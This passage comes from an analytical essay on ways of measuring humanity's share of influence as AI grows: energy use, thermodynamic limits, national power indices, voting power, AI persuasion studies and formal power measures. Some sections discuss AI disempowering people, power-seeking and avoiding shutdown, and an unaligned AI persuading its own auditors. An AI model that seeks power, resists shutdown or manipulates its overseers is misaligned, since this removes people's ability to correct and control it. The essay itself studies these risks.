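Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* that in 2020 people harvested plants containing 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon, including losses during harvest, and prevented the growth of another 1.4 billion. The total, 11.7 billion tonnes, is 19% of what would have grown if nobody had used the land. The share was 68% on cropland, 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forests. Official statistics mostly leave out the energy in this harvest. Dry plant matter contains about 37 million joules per kilogram of carbon,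 so the harvest contained about 380 exajoules, nearly two thirds as much energy as the commercial supply.

Other estimates are higher. Research on planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on human damage to the environment, gives 30%, according to *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?*. That research compares present appropriation with plant growth before industrialisation, which *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives as 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Definitions of appropriation also vary. *Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) 1910 to 2005* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) includes plants destroyed in fires that people cause. Researchers also have to model how much would grow without people, because nobody can observe it. Most models that Matej and colleagues compared gave around 60 billion tonnes for 2000, but one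 gave 78 billion.

Appropriation is a better measure of people's effect on nature than of the resources they hold. A car park increases appropriation, though nobody gets the plants that would have grown there. If a farmer uses fertiliser to grow an extra tonne and harvests all of it, appropriation does not change, because the amount left for other species is the same.

### Electricity for data centres

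If AI systems held energy of their own, most of it would probably be electricity in data centres. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres used 1.7% of it.

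That is an average of 55 gigawatts. Gurses estimates that generating and delivering that power took about 130 gigawatts, mainly because power plants lose energy as heat, and that this was 0.7% of the world's energy supply. Even if AI systems had controlled every data centre on Earth, the human share of energy would have been above 99%.

Data centres are using a rising share of the world's electricity. The IEA now expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years and reached 17 gigawatts in September 2026. It expects shortages of memory chips, power equipment and grid connections to slow further growth.

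*Starry Messages* (2010) puts the power use of a human body at about 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. Their brains use about a fifth of this, or around 160 gigawatts, three times as much as all data centres. At the end of 2025, human brains together had about 500 times as much computing power as all AI chips. The gap in watts is much smaller, partly because a chip uses more power than a brain for the same amount of computing and partly because data centres do much else besides AI.

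Measuring energy could also miss rapid growth in what AI does. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI systems do ten times as many tasks with a tenth of the energy for each, their electricity use stays the same. In practice it has risen, because newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035. So AI could come to direct a large part of the economy while the human share of energy hardly changed.

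### The least energy a computation needs

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. When a computer erases one bit, it must give off at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. This is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At 300 K it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

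The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy cannot fall. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system might be in. Erasing a random bit, which could be 0 or 1, always leaves it at 0, so the memory's entropy falls by *k* ln 2. The entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

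Cold surroundings gain more entropy from each joule of heat, so the same energy could support more computing in the cold. The radiation left over from the early universe, which fills space, has a temperature of 2.7 K. A computer that gave off its heat at that temperature could erase 110 times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. Refrigerating a computer in a warm place doesn't achieve this, because the refrigerator needs energy too.

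Today's computers use far more energy than the limit. Gurses cites an industry figure of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one switching event in a fast chip in 2023, more than 200,000 times the minimum at 300 K. Future machines could in principle avoid most erasures by calculating in reversible steps, which have no minimum energy, but they would still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse.

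### Whether it pays to wait

If energy is worth more in the cold, a patient holder might save it until the universe has cooled. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that this could be why people have not seen any aliens. According to their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer counterpart of hibernation, advanced civilisations claimed their resources long ago and are lying dormant until a colder era.

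As space expands, its background radiation cools. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the temperature will level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The Earth's mass, converted entirely to energy, would support more computing in that era than the observable universe could today.

The practical gain would be smaller, because near the lowest temperature it would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ K is a more realistic operating temperature, and the background will reach it in about 270 billion years. At that temperature, a joule could still erase nearly 300 million times as many bits as it can now.

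On this view, a share of energy could be badly misleading. Suppose people hold 99% of all energy and use it immediately on computing that gives off its heat at 2.7 K, while an AI holds 1% and waits to compute until it can give off heat at 10⁻⁸ K. The AI would erase almost three million times as many bits as people did.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this argument confuses energy with free energy. It assumes that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things not yet in equilibrium with one another, and a civilisation can put the entropy in them instead.

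Consider a hot block at 400 K and a cold one at 100 K, each of which takes one joule to warm by one kelvin. An engine between them uses the heat flow to erase bits and releases the heat from the erasures into the cold block. The engine stops when both blocks reach 250 K. By then, their total entropy has risen by ln(250² ÷ (400 × 100)), or 0.45 joules per kelvin, enough to erase about 4.7 × 10²² bits. The temperature of space does not appear in the calculation, so the engine's owner gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

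Bennett and colleagues therefore count negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, now or in a trillion years. A civilisation would gain from waiting only once it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it would do better to claim more matter. Even matter with no negentropy left would be useful, because a civilisation could build containers from it, trap some background radiation inside and exploit the temperature difference as the radiation outside cooled.

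The reply seems right about the present universe, where stars are much hotter than the space around them, but its claims about the distant future are less certain. Sandberg and colleagues had not specified a full model, so Bennett and colleagues built a simple one. They warn that a more realistic treatment of cosmic expansion might overturn both arguments.

The reply also assumes that a civilisation manages its waste heat with great care. A civilisation that lets this heat escape into space does lose what it might have gained by keeping it until later, and people today let nearly all of theirs escape. Over very long periods, when a holder uses energy may matter less than how much it wastes. In that case, negentropy is a better unit than the joule, but energy statistics do not report it.

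### When one joule does more than another

A joule does more for some holders than for others, which is a problem for the symmetry condition. Gurses finds that the energy needed for a logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, a factor of about 500 billion. Someone with 1950s computers would therefore need about 500 billion joules to match the computation a rival does with one. The Kardashev scale ignores efficiency, so it would rank the two equally only if they used equal power.

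This problem might shrink as technology matures. Once every holder has machines close to the physical limits, none could get much more from a joule than the others. Energy may therefore be a better measure in the distant future than in the next few decades, when a secret improvement in chips or software could still multiply one side's advantage.

Better technology would do less to remove differences in location. In early 2026, war in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and cut off oil and gas exports from the Persian Gulf. The exporters still had their oil and gas but could not deliver them. Whoever could close the strait had influence over far more energy than they owned.

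The oil shocks of the 1970s show what control of a minority of the world's energy can do. In 1973 the members of OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, supplied half the world's oil, and oil supplied 46% of the world's energy, so OPEC supplied about 23% of that energy. It began setting its own prices, and an embargo on several large consumers followed. By 1980, after Iran's revolution had caused a second shock, the inflation-adjusted price of crude oil was ten times its level at the start of the decade. Growth in world oil consumption slowed from 7.8% a year before 1973 to 2.2% a year between 1973 and 1979, according to the Energy Institute.

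Energy can also be useless without equipment that only a few producers make. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA warns that some inputs to advanced power electronics come from very few countries, notably China. Data centres are also concentrated, with about 80% of their capacity in China, the United States and the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Authorities in those places could cut the power to most of the world's AI, at least while it depended on their grids.

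A holder also has to be able to defend its energy, which a count of joules doesn't measure. The IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Solar farms are vulnerable too, because they are large, fragile and hard to hide. Sandberg and colleagues' aestivation hypothesis assumes that a dormant civilisation can keep control of its territory for billions of years, and they accept that the hypothesis fails if invaders could take that territory.

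### What joules and prices can each settle

If falling prices reduce a holder's share of wealth, a physical count can show whether the holder can do any less than before. Physical counts can also cover holdings that never reach a market. If an AI system built a power plant for its own use, there would be no sale price, but inspectors could still measure the plant's output. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite.

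Amounts of energy and matter can also show whether people have enough, which a share cannot. Everyone's food supplies about 800 gigawatts, or 4% of current world energy use. If AI systems expanded the total a thousandfold, that food would be only 0.004% of it, but nobody would need to go hungry. If AI systems instead took farmland for solar panels, food production would fall, but the human share of wealth might hold steady because the landowners would be paid.

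Prices better reflect how useful different resources are. A joule of electricity usually costs more than a joule of coal because it can do more, and oil sells for less when it cannot leave port. World energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years while the economy has grown 14-fold, so counting joules misses the fact that people now produce more than twice as much with each one.

Prices also make it possible to add up energy and matter. The physical conversion, *E* = *mc*², doesn't account for how useful matter is. It makes a kilogram of anything equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is as much energy as the world uses in about 80 minutes. But nobody can get that much energy from a kilogram of gravel, and the conversion gives gravel the same value as an equal mass of computer chips. Counting kilograms has the same fault. By the estimates that Sandberg and colleagues use, about 85% of the mass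 in a large group of galaxies is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use.

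## Political and military power as the measure

Governments can tax wealth, cut off a data centre's electricity and close a strait to oil tankers, so political and military power can override holdings of money, chips or energy. Political scientists calculate shares of this power in two main ways. They add up the resources states could use in a conflict, or they work out how often each voter can change the result of a vote.

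### Adding up what states have

The most widely used index of states' resources is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), part of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers 1816 to 2022. For each country, the index averages six shares of the world total:

CINC = (share of military spending + share of military personnel + share of energy consumption + share of iron and steel production + share of urban population + share of total population) ÷ 6

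A country with 25% of the world's military spending, 15% of its energy consumption and 5% of each of the other four scores 10%.

Averaging makes each score depend heavily on every indicator. Because of a typing error, an early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. Correcting the number lowered Russia's score from 11% to 5%.

The index would be a poor measure of humanity's share of influence, because three of the six indicators count people. If AI systems did all the military spending, used all the energy and made all the steel, humanity would still score 50%. A country that replaced its soldiers with more effective drones would lose points for having fewer personnel.

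### Subtracting the costs

In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Beckley (2018) objects that gross totals such as population and GDP leave out what a country spends on running and protecting itself. A billion poor farmers produce a lot, but they eat most of it, and their government has to police and defend them all. Beckley therefore subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets. Liabilities are hard to measure for past centuries, so he also uses a shortcut. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, in which other scholars discuss his book, describes it as GDP multiplied by GDP per person.

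Suppose one country has 400 million people who each produce $600 a year, and another has 25 million who each produce $3,200. The larger country has 75% of their combined GDP ($240 billion out of $320 billion). By Beckley's shortcut, it has only 36% of their combined power, because its output per person is much lower.

Beckley tested both kinds of measure against the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and the net measure predicted them more accurately. China had the world's largest economy for most of the nineteenth century but lost both Opium Wars to Britain, which was much richer per person. The CINC also ranked the Soviet Union above the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither measure captures how badly each side wants to win, which may matter in cases like the Vietnam War, where the United States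 was far ahead of North Vietnam on both measures and still lost.

Beckley's shortcut does not work for AI systems, which could have output but have no population to divide it by. It is still possible to subtract their costs from their output. If people produce $90 a year and need $60 of it to feed, house and police themselves, while AI systems produce $10 and need $2 for upkeep, people have 90% of gross output but 79% of net output. The net share is more relevant to a war or a race to invest, where only the surplus is available. But feeding and housing themselves is much of the reason people want influence, and it seems perverse to call humanity stronger if it spends less on that.

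### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Votes can be as misleading a measure as military strength, although they look easier to count. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each voter's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that voter.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
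|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is critical three times, B once and C once. Dividing by the total of five gives A an index of 3/5, and B and C 1/5 each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each can only supply the votes A lacks.

In the Shapley–Shubik index, voters instead join a coalition one at a time in random order, and each voter's power is the probability of being the one who brings it up to the quota. A gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, so even in this small example the share of power depends on the index.

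If A and B were human parties and C an AI system, people would have 99% of the votes but, by the Banzhaf index, only 80% of the power. If A and B always voted together, C would have no power. The AI's influence therefore comes entirely from disagreement between the human parties, whereas the human share of wealth is the same however people divide their holdings.

A voter can also have votes but no power. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. In a weighted vote, a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Its Banzhaf index was therefore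 zero, although it had 5.9% of the votes.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this textbook case applies only to weighted votes on Commission proposals. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth country, so Luxembourg could decide the matter by joining them.

Luxembourg might also have gained power by agreeing with Belgium and the Netherlands to settle their position by majority and cast all five of their votes together. If every country is equally likely to vote yes or no, Belgium and the Netherlands disagree half the time, and Luxembourg then decides how the bloc votes. The bloc decides the result when exactly two of the three large countries are in favour, which happens three times in eight. Luxembourg would therefore have had a 3/16 chance of deciding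 the result, the same as each of its partners.

More countries joined in 1973, and the Council changed the weights. Luxembourg now had two votes, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. Its share of the votes fell to 3.4% (2 of 58), but it gained power. The four largest members had 40 votes together, one short of the 41 they needed, and Luxembourg could now supply the missing vote.

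Both indices leave out influence that does not come from voting. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the other governments talking to France. The following year he proposed a compromise and chaired the meetings that ended the crisis. An AI system with no vote could also have this kind of influence, by giving advice or drafting proposals.

### AI systems in government

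No AI system can lawfully vote in an election or sit in a legislature, so the human share of formal political power is 100%. Albania came closest to an exception in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. The official decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so he still formally holds the power. How much control people have in practice depends on whether officials examine Diella's decisions about contracts and can reverse them.

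AI systems have also helped to write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance drafted by ChatGPT. A councillor had prompted it for a rule to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the draft unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them that ChatGPT had written it. People chose the ordinance's purpose and cast every vote, and any councillor could have proposed an amendment, but the others could not consider how much to trust ChatGPT's drafting.

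In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked AI services for a second opinion. He still made the decisions, and outsiders cannot tell whether the answers ever changed one. A count of votes and offices would miss cases like this one, and too few are known to show how much governments rely on AI.

### Whether governments would still need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their say over governments while keeping every vote and office. They think elections are only part of the reason governments serve people, and perhaps the smaller part. Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers and police, and even a dictator has to find people willing to work for the secret police. This need gives governments a reason to educate people, keep them reasonably content and sometimes extend their rights.

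Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken this dependence in three areas. The first is tax. If most revenue comes from AI companies' profits, a government loses less money when it neglects its citizens' education or health. The precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the population, and people who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics.

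Automated security forces would remove another restraint. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they might stage a coup if the government mistreats their families. Machines might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they begin.

Officials and judges now use discretion when they apply laws. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, they would have less of that discretion, and the laws might become too complicated for citizens to use or criticise without AI help. Politicians might still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to tell them what the laws meant.

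Governments would have strong reasons to automate anyway, since a country that kept people in these roles might fall behind its rivals. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would not make governments depend on their citizens' taxes again. Citizens would instead depend on payments that the government could threaten to withhold.

The Banzhaf index can describe the change in the army. If an order takes effect only when both the ruler and the soldiers go along with it, each has an index of 1/2, because both are critical to the only winning coalition. If the ruler replaces the soldiers with machines that always obey, the ruler's index rises to 1. The human share stays at 100%, because the soldiers' power has gone to another person. If the machines can refuse, they have the soldiers' half, and the human share falls to 50%.

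The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that laws and elections can keep working without the dependence on citizens that helped create them. Most retired people do no paid work or military service, yet governments compete for their support because they vote. A politician who needs 51% of the vote has to please voters regardless of who pays the taxes. The evidence on rentier states is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

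These examples are encouraging about taxes but are weaker evidence about force. Norway's soldiers and officials are still people, and a government would need their cooperation to cancel an election or stop paying pensions. Nobody has seen a democracy without that human check. Developers might be able to replace it, for example by training military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders and letting courts and legislatures inspect the training. How well this worked would depend largely on who could change the training and whether the systems applied the law as lawmakers intended.

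Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in policymaking, the courts and the security forces, along with the complexity of legislation. Complexity is weak evidence, since most people found laws hard to read long before AI. They also suggest measuring how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, which is a more direct measure of human influence. Humans could cast every vote and still have very little influence if replacing a government left its policies unchanged.

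### AI systems that change voters' minds

Elections protect people's influence only to the extent that voters' opinions are their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI can out-argue skilled people. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human.

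In the first three experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with the non-political chat.

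| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Participants who initially opposed the policy were also more likely to end up supporting it after talking to AI (48%) than after talking to human persuaders (24–34%, depending on the group of persuaders).

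Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their deficit against the AI systems in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but their own scores improved so little that the change could have been chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

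The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with the non-political chat.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. If AI had such a conversation with a tenth of all voters, average agreement would be about 1.3 points higher at first but only 0.2 points higher some months later. That might matter in a very close referendum, although the study measured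 agreement on a scale rather than votes. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the study did not test them.

Reaching a tenth of voters would also be difficult. The participants were paid to have long text conversations with strangers, and most voters would not sit through one. People may also be more persuasive face to face, or with friends who already trust them.

In these experiments the researchers decided what the AI systems would argue for, so the influence over participants was still human. In politics, that influence would belong partly to whoever could pay for the best systems. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An unaligned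 AI could choose its own positions, and it might persuade the people responsible for auditing it.

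## Influence as control over outcomes

Shares of wealth, chips and votes measure influence by what people hold, but people can hold these things and still change nothing. For example, Luxembourg's vote on Commission proposals made no difference to the results in the early Council of the European Economic Community. Another approach is to measure counterfactual control, the difference an agent's choices make, or could make, to what happens.

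### Power, ability and luck

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave this idea its classic form in *The Concept of Power* (1957). One person has power over another, in his view, if they can get the other to do things the other would not have done anyway. He measured it as a difference between two probabilities:

power = *p*₁ − *p*₂

One person's power over another can be measured as *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability that the second person does something if the first acts, and *p*₂ is the probability if the first does not. If a union's threat to strike raises the chance of a pay rise from 20% to 70%, the union's power over that decision is 0.5. The same subtraction works for any outcome, including how the long-run future turns out.

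The two probabilities are hard to estimate from past behaviour. Dahl described a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the Senate will vote and sides with the majority. In the voting record, the chameleon looks as powerful as a leader whom everyone follows. Similarly, a manager who always orders what an AI system was about to do anyway would look as much in charge as one whose orders the system follows.

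William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compares Dahl's definition with one from James March, who treated influence as the ability to narrow the range of outcomes. If someone can veto two of ten plans and nobody was going to choose those two, the veto counts as influence by March's definition because it can narrow the range, but not by Dahl's because using it changes no probabilities.

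In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that, roughly, an agent has power over an issue if, whichever result the agent wanted, wanting it would lead the agent to do something that produced it. Someone who would get a new road by asking for it, but would also get it by objecting, has no power over the road.

The philosopher David Braybrooke objected that, on Goldman's account, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger as Chief Justice some thirty years later. Braybrooke thought Nixon might have been able to acquire that power but did not yet have it. Goldman replied in *Power, time, and cost*. The dispute matters for measuring humanity's share of influence because an AI system that controls nothing today might be able to gain a great deal of control within a year. A measure that leaves out powers an agent could acquire would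 miss this system until it had already gained control, but including those powers requires estimating how likely the system is to succeed.

In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He divided a person's success, meaning their chance of getting the result they want, into two parts. Luck is the chance of getting it without trying, and decisiveness is what trying adds. Suppose Ann wants a law that has a 90% chance of passing without her help and 92% with it. Ben wants a different law, and his help raises its chance from 10% to 50%. Ann is more likely to get what she wants, but Ben has 20 times as much decisiveness.

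### Two formal measures

Dahl's measure covers one outcome at a time. Flexible influence serves many possible goals, so a measure of it must cover many outcomes at once. Computer scientists have proposed two ways to do this.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to later states of the world. It treats the world as a telephone line down which the agent sends a message by choosing what to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, write it for the simplest case as

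empowerment = the maximum of *I*(action; later state)

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that someone who sees the later state learns about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. If every action has a certain result and the agent can reach *k* different states, empowerment is log₂ *k*.

The second measure, POWER, comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do if it pursued each goal perfectly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the definition as

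POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

A goal here assigns a reward to each state. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the agent's current state, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best possible plan starting there. Each reward in that total is multiplied by *γ* for every step it lies in the future. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

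Thorstad illustrates POWER with an agent that can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left, or shut down. It cannot reverse any of these choices. Each room has two spots, and the agent can move between them. It can stay indefinitely at either spot in the right room, but at only one in the left room, where it has to leave the other spot after a single step.

As a numerical example, suppose the reward for each place is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient, with *γ* close to 1.

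| Where the agent goes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Left-hand room | 1 bit | 0.58 |
| Shutdown | 0 bits | 0.50 |

After shutdown, the agent gets the reward of a single spot forever, which averages 1/2. In the right room it can stay at the better of two spots, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3. In the left room it can stay at only one of the spots. If that spot is the better one, the agent does as well as in the right room. If not, the best it can do is alternate between the two, which lowers the room's overall average to 7/12. Empowerment is the same for both rooms because it measures only that the agent could be at either spot at any later moment, not whether it can stay at the one it prefers.

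Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most reward functions, under a formal definition of "most". Thorstad accepts the mathematics but objects to using it to predict that AI systems will disempower humanity. The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can have many options without controlling anybody else. A measured rise in an AI system's POWER therefore doesn't by itself show that people have lost any.

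### Unlabelled buttons

Both measures credit an agent with what it could do if it knew how, so they overrate the owner of the unlabelled remote control in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. Heitzig and Potham, who work at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independently, have a measure that avoids this problem. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability *p* that the person would actually reach it, given what they know and how often they make mistakes. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham prefer,

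individual power = log₂(the sum of *p*² over all possible goals)

Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of *k* goals they choose has log₂ *k* bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability, so two certain options count for more than four that each work half the time.

The next table applies all three measures to a person with two buttons and two possible outcomes, both permanent. Her goal is one of these outcomes.

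| The buttons | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, and always work | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Labelled, but do the opposite one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.63 | 0.70 bits |
| Disconnected, and a coin toss decides | 0 bits | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| Unlabelled, and always work | 1 bit | 0.67 | −1 bit |

If the buttons have no labels, she has to guess and reaches either goal half the time. Her score on Heitzig and Potham's measure is therefore the same as if the buttons were disconnected, while her scores on empowerment and POWER are the maximum possible.

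Going from a coin toss to perfect buttons raises empowerment by 1 bit and POWER by 0.17. The unreliable buttons in the second row provide 53% of the gain in empowerment but 80% of the gain in POWER, so a claim that people have kept most of their control could depend on which measure someone chose.

More options can also leave a person with less power, even when she knows what each one does. Heitzig and Potham assume that people pick the wrong option more often as the number of options grows. For a person who chooses fairly carefully (a rationality parameter of 3 in their model), power peaks at about 19 options. With that many, she gets the option she intends 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she gets it 17% of the time and has 1.5 bits, although her empowerment has risen from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

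The accuracy of these figures depends on the model of human behaviour used to calculate them. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system using their measure might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model, and so overestimate how capable people are.

### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to use their measure as an objective. They tested it in a small simulated grid with one human, where a locked door kept the human from reaching a particular square. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach, and its only goal was to increase the human's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The test shows that the measure can produce sensible behaviour in a very simple setting, but not that anyone could calculate it for a society.

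With more than one person, the robot also needs a rule for combining their scores. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive one from a list of axioms, such as that everyone counts equally and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. If *I* is a person's power in bits, the result is

aggregate power = −log₂(the sum over all people of 2^(−ξ*I*))

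The parameter *ξ* sets how strongly the rule protects the least powerful. With *ξ* at 1, two people with 1 bit of power each have an aggregate of 0. If one of them loses her last choice and drops to 0 bits, no increase in the other's power can bring the aggregate back to 0.

We can't get humanity's share of influence by dividing this aggregate by some larger total, because the aggregate is not a sum of people's power. If eight billion people could each reach about a million goals (20 bits), the aggregate would be −12.9 bits. If the population doubled and everyone kept the same power, it would fall by another bit. These results would be odd for a sum, but they fit the rule's purpose, which is to direct a robot's attention to whoever has the least power.

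The formula also leaves out what AI systems can do. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells people everything it finds, some of which only the robot can understand well enough to use. Human power rises, but the robot's may rise more. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem. It would be a problem under Christiano's goal of keeping humanity's present share of influence, even though everybody could do more than before. The formula also omits people's power over one another, which Heitzig and Potham leave to future work.

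*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a much simpler measure, which rates people's influence over the direction of civilisation from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The rating isn't a share of a fixed total, so 0.6 for people does not imply 0.4 for AI. It also doesn't specify which people have the influence or who decides what counts as strong. More usefully, the paper separates how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. People who have delegated nearly everything but could take it back would score low on current influence but still have a good chance of avoiding permanent loss.

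### Why the differences do not add up to a whole

A share requires parts that add up to a total. Differences in outcomes do not add up this way, unlike wealth, where each dollar belongs to one holder.

Suppose a person and an AI system can each open a gate alone by pressing a button, and both press. The gate would have opened without the person's press, so she made no difference, and neither did the AI. Their individual differences add up to 0, even though the gate would have stayed shut if neither had pressed. If the gate instead needs both buttons, it would have stayed shut if either one had not pressed, so each made a difference of 1 and the total is 2.

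Control can also disappear without anyone gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI could disrupt people's lives badly enough to take away their control without gaining any itself. If an AI system jammed the gate so that nobody could open it, the human share of control over the gate would be undefined, because human control and total control would both be zero.

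Even where everyone's score is positive, shares calculated from the scores can be meaningless. In the rooms example, an agent that has shut down has a POWER of 0.50. If a second agent were in the right-hand room, the first would have 43% of their combined POWER, though it can do nothing. A share of bits can also differ greatly from a share of reachable goals. If people can reach a thousand goals and an AI a million, people have a third of the bits but only 0.1% of the goals.

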